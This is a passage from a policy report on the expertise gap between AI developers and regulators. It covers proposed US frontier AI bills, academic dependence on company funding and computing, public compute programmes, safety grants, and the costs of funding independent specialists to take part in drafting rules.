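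Officials sometimes defer to developers by choice. A White House official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise, and wanted them to reach a consensus on their preferences. More testers at CAISI would not change the mind of an official who thinks that way.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

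| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

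The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to address expertise asymmetry. Under it, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them, so they would see unreleased systems that regulators now often don't know exist. CAISI could also require developers to keep capability growth within set bounds and maintain human oversight, so its testers would for the first time work for a body with power over the rules.

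Evaluators working inside a company could get much of the information they would need in the invented dispute. They could see how long a test takes, question the engineers who built it and learn what a delay costs. But they could also grow too close to the people they were checking. To prevent this, the US nuclear regulator normally moves its on-site inspectors after at most seven years. AI evaluators might need to move much sooner because the work changes so quickly, and a government with few of them would struggle to rotate them.

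Placing ten evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would require 60 people, equal to roughly half the technical staff of the British institute. Under the other two bills, private verifiers would do the recruiting instead of the government, but they would be trying to hire the same people.

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, while most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues regard the delay as the bill's biggest problem, but CAISI might need that time to hire and train evaluators. If the halting power came before the evaluators were ready, the Secretary would have to decide whether to stop a model based largely on what its developer said about it.

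## Can public funding build independent expertise?

Few experts can test models or draft safety codes, and many of them have worked for a developer or rely on one for their research. Public funding could increase the number of independent experts by providing university researchers with computers and grants that no developer controls. It could also pay for charities, unions and consumer groups to follow a drafting process closely enough to challenge developers' claims.

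### How much do academics depend on companies?

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) made an early attempt to measure how many academics technology companies fund. Their paper, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compares these companies with tobacco firms, which had funded academic research partly to protect their reputation. They searched the CVs and websites of computer science professors at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto for grants and awards from 14 technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received such money. Another 118 disclosed too little about their funding to classify, so the confirmed share of all 267 professors was 29%. The data are more than six years old, and these four elite universities probably attract more company money than most.

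Newer studies count papers instead of professors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the funding statements in papers from ten leading AI conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) checked where researchers who published on language processing worked. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) searched public records for recent funding, joint work or employment linking authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X.

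| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI papers acknowledging company money, 2018–2022 | 10%, against 51% for public or non-profit money |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language-processing papers with a company-affiliated author | 28% for 2000–2024, and more than a third in 2024 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Social media papers in leading journals with a recent company tie | 49% |

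The results differ partly because a funding statement reveals much less than a search of an author's past. Only 20% of the social media papers disclosed a company tie anywhere in the text. Of the social media papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a company tie. Social media research is only a rough guide to AI safety research, but scientists in both fields need data that companies hold.

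Public and non-profit funders still support far more AI papers than companies do. Academics depend on companies more for computing power than for funding, mainly for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four was also the median number of GPUs used in accepted papers on large general-purpose models, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), so researchers can publish good work with that many. The mean was 46 because a few projects used many more.

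Small projects are also becoming less common. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that, among language-processing papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025. Papers with company involvement reported more computing power. A university group can still study how a small model behaves, but it can therefore rarely check a developer's claim about training a large one.

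Researchers leaving for industry jobs add to the dependence. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Governments have not matched the companies' spending. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

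### Does company money bias the findings?

None of these counts shows that a company changed a result. Bosten and Kleinberg define a conflict of interest as having an interest that tends to interfere with one's judgement, whether or not one acts on it. They cite worrying evidence from other fields, including a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies without industry money. A comparable test for AI safety would check whether company-funded studies reached more convenient answers than other studies of the same question.

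The evidence is better on which topics researchers choose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Companies may have drawn researchers towards studying user behaviour, or they may have funded people who already preferred that topic. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would leave officials with less evidence about the platforms.

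Tobacco companies benefited from funding research even when the researchers were honest. Abdalla and Abdalla describe an industry research council that spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Much of that work was good science, and the companies cited it in court as proof of their responsibility. Their motives became public only through litigation. Nobody has comparable records for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that those companies intend to distort research.

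A skewed choice of research topics could affect a safety code more than a few biased findings would. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that corporate AI research leans towards testing and alignment before release and gives less attention to problems in use, such as bias. A drafter deciding whether discrimination belongs on a list of compulsory risks could therefore find too few papers on the subject, even if all of them were accurate.

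### Public computing power

The main American remedy is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 private partners. AI companies and their suppliers provide much of what the pilot offers. The table draws on FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* and an NSF announcement.

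| Company | Contribution | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its own platform | General |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its own cloud | General |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for its models | Research on safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or accounts | Colleges that mainly serve Black and other minority students |
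| Anthropic | Access to Claude for ten researchers | Climate change |
| Voltage Park | One million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs | General |

These gifts are useful, and OpenAI's credits support the kind of research a code drafter needs. But the donor decides how much to give and can stop giving. An academic who relies on OpenAI credits to test OpenAI's models is in much the same position as a government institute whose access developers grant voluntarily.

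The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). Divided equally among 900 teams, Voltage Park's gift would give each one only four GPUs for less than 12 days. Even if one team got the whole gift and each GPU performed 400 trillion calculations a second, the total would be about 1.4% of the 10^26 calculations that bring a model under California's SB 53.

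Congress has had a much larger plan since 2023. The task force that designed NAIRR asked for $2.6 billion over six years (Stanford HAI, *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource*, 2023), including $55 million to $65 million a year for operations, according to FedScoop. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to set up a permanent operations centre. That is $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the task force's figure for operations. The award can't pay for research or new computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF has separately started a $100 million programme that will initially support ten regional computing hubs (Bennet, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, 2026).

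Publicly funded computing does not automatically help the researchers with the fewest resources. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, people at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of NSF's shared national computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities also have more staff to help with applications.

Europe's counterpart is EuroHPC, a joint programme of the EU and participating countries with 12 supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is open to scientists, public bodies and companies working on EU-funded projects. Expert reviewers assess the applications, and successful teams get six months of free access. In return, they must acknowledge it in their publications, take part in events and submit a report. High demand can make some machines unavailable.

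A single award can be large. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, written by a member of one successful team, describes an allocation of 60,000 node-hours on a machine in Luxembourg, worth about $300,000. Each node has four GPUs, so the allocation was enough to run about 55 GPUs continuously for six months, nearly 14 times what the typical academic in the American survey could use. That is enough for serious experiments on medium-sized models but far too little to train a frontier model.

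The EU is providing more money, but mostly for using AI in science. Its RAISE programme has €107 million for grants and related work, and the EU has set aside another €600 million to buy researchers time on planned giant computing centres, according to Agence Europe. An early €30 million call for proposals was for AI models in fields such as materials science and climate change, Science|Business reported. Such projects train people who understand large models, and some of those people may later work on safety, but the projects do not produce evidence about a developer's safeguards.

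### Public grants for safety research

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives grants for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The institute says the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with a limit of £1 million each. The average grant was about £450,000, enough to employ two or three researchers for a couple of years.

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the UK Alignment Project's funding, the UK government announced in February 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the project. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the institute oversees selection and that OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects. Pooling the money is much better than a direct grant because a researcher who criticises OpenAI does not have to ask OpenAI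 for more funding. It doesn't remove developers' influence over the topic, since alignment is a subject they already study and like to fund. The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether they have produced evidence that rule-writers could use.

Companies keep more control when they make grants themselves. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each, paid in credits for Tinker, its own product. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics but also invites other ideas about models that anyone can download. Credits can't pay a salary, so the grants mainly help researchers who already have a salary.

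Company support can also grow until a public body would struggle to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is about three times the AI Security Institute's yearly funding. If the laboratory's work later informs rules on biological risks from AI, its staff will have to judge two companies whose withdrawal could halt their research.

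Researchers who want to avoid company money have found public grants harder to get in the United States. The National Science Foundation's total funding held steady in the 2025 budget year, but it made about 20% fewer new grants and approved 19% of applications, down from 26%, according to Allen and Taufer. Larger grants to fewer teams may suit projects that need a lot of computing, but they are less helpful for building a broad supply of people who can question a developer.

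### Philanthropic money and its critics

Philanthropists fund much of the AI safety work that neither governments nor companies pay for. Their donations have let METR refuse money from frontier developers. Philanthropists can also decide quickly. In 2026 Astralis Foundation promised most applicants an answer within eight weeks when it offered about $10 million for work on how "middle powers" (countries other than the US and China) could help make AI safe.

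Critics object that funders attach their own priorities to the money. The call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, sets out which projects the funders want and which they won't support. It is based on the view that middle powers should build leverage and use it to make AI safer, so a researcher who doubts that view is unlikely to apply. The critics of METR quoted earlier made a similar complaint about effective altruism. In the interview study *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one expert thought the AI safety community was probably prejudiced against traditional academic research.

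Philanthropy and industry also overlap. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Another of his organisations, Schmidt Sciences, backs the Alignment Project. Officials can't treat a foundation's money as independent simply because none of it came from a company, though these ties don't make the research wrong.

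The criticism also applies to governments, since the British institute has said it will not focus on bias. When a funder publishes its priorities, readers can at least take them into account. The best protection is probably to have several funders that disagree.

### Paying people to take part

Research grants pay people to produce evidence, but someone also has to present it to the people drafting the rules. The EU funds the consumer body ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation to do this for technical standards. California has a much older system that ties payment to a particular decision.

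Since the 1980s, California has compensated outsiders who take part in utility cases. When an electricity company asks the state's Public Utilities Commission for higher rates, a consumer group can become a party to the case, present its own expert witnesses and question the company's. To be paid, the group must represent customers, and either be unable to take part without financial hardship or have members who each have too little at stake to justify the cost. It must also make a "substantial contribution", meaning the commission adopts at least part of one of its factual, legal or policy arguments. The utility pays the award at market rates and recovers the money through customers' bills.

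A 2013 review of the programme by the California State Auditor found that the commission generally followed state law in making awards but often missed its deadline for deciding claims, so groups had to wait to be reimbursed. The audit did not test whether paid participation led to better decisions. Experienced groups such as The Utility Reform Network have received a large share of the awards, so the programme may be better at supporting established expert critics than at bringing in new ones.

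Several features would be hard to copy for AI. A utility has customers who can't easily leave and a regulator that sets its prices, so the state can add the cost to bills. Frontier developers have neither, so a legislature would probably have to charge them a fee instead. A utility case also ends in a reasoned decision that shows whose arguments the commission adopted. The chairs of the EU code explained only some of their changes, and the White House accord had no public proceeding where anyone could have earned an award.

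Under payment by results, the same commission decides the case and the award, which gives a group some reason to make arguments the commission is likely to accept. Fixed grants paid in advance would be better suited to drafting AI safety rules, because they would also support a critic who is proved right only later.

The most important difference is access to evidence. Parties in a California utility case can demand relevant documents and data from the company. A paid participant in the EU drafting process would have had the same drafts as everyone else.

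### What would one specialist cost?

The table shows the estimated cost of employing one person full time for ten months, roughly the length of the EU drafting process. The salaries, travel and computing costs are assumptions. The first column is for a policy specialist in Brussels on €70,000 a year, and the second is for someone experienced in testing models on €150,000, a little below the top pay at the British institute.

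| Cost | Policy specialist | Technical specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Ten months' salary | €58,300 | €125,000 |
| Employer's social contributions, at 27% | €15,800 | €33,800 |
| Travel, as most meetings were online | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Model access and computing | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Office, management and administration, at 25% of the above | €22,000 | €43,200 |
| Total | About €110,000 | About €216,000 |

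One policy specialist for each of the EU code's four working groups would have cost about €440,000. ANEC's average yearly EU grant of €1.37 million would pay for about ten such specialists over ten months, but only if ANEC dropped all its other standards work. The trade unions' grant would pay for fewer than three.

The five American companies that spent more than €35 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025 could have hired about 265 policy specialists with ten months of that money, though their lobbyists also work on many subjects besides AI. Four extra people would hardly have closed the gap in policy staff that a civil society source described during the drafting.

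However, matching the companies' numbers may be unnecessary by Krishna and Morgan's reasoning. Within the comment period, a full-time specialist could have read all 66 pages of the second draft, compared it with the first and consulted outside experts. A technical specialist could also have run small experiments on public models to test a claim that a check was infeasible.

### What money cannot buy

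Neither specialist could have paid to join the provider workshops or to see a developer's unpublished test results. Public computing has the same limit. Researchers can use it to study models that are available to outsiders, but not to find out how an unreleased model behaved in internal tests or which experiments a company abandoned. Interviewees in *Studying People to Study AI* likewise stressed industry's access to data on how people use AI at scale.

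Universities can't easily produce equivalent results. Industry made nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to Allen and Taufer. They add that the computing used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, a public computer that seems large when a government orders it may be relatively small by the time it opens.

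Abdalla and Abdalla argue that well-designed laws could force companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar for social media. Approved researchers who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding can request unpublished data from the largest platforms. The EU code gives independent evaluators free access to a model after release, which is useful but too late to inform the decision to release it.

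Developers may soon share more unpublished evidence with one another than with outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that no government regulator backs the authority, the same objection Ramzanali and Lenhart made to Hassabis's proposal. Lawmakers could require the authority to open its test results to publicly funded researchers, under rules that protect trade secrets. This access would cost the public very little, but it would require a law or the companies' consent.
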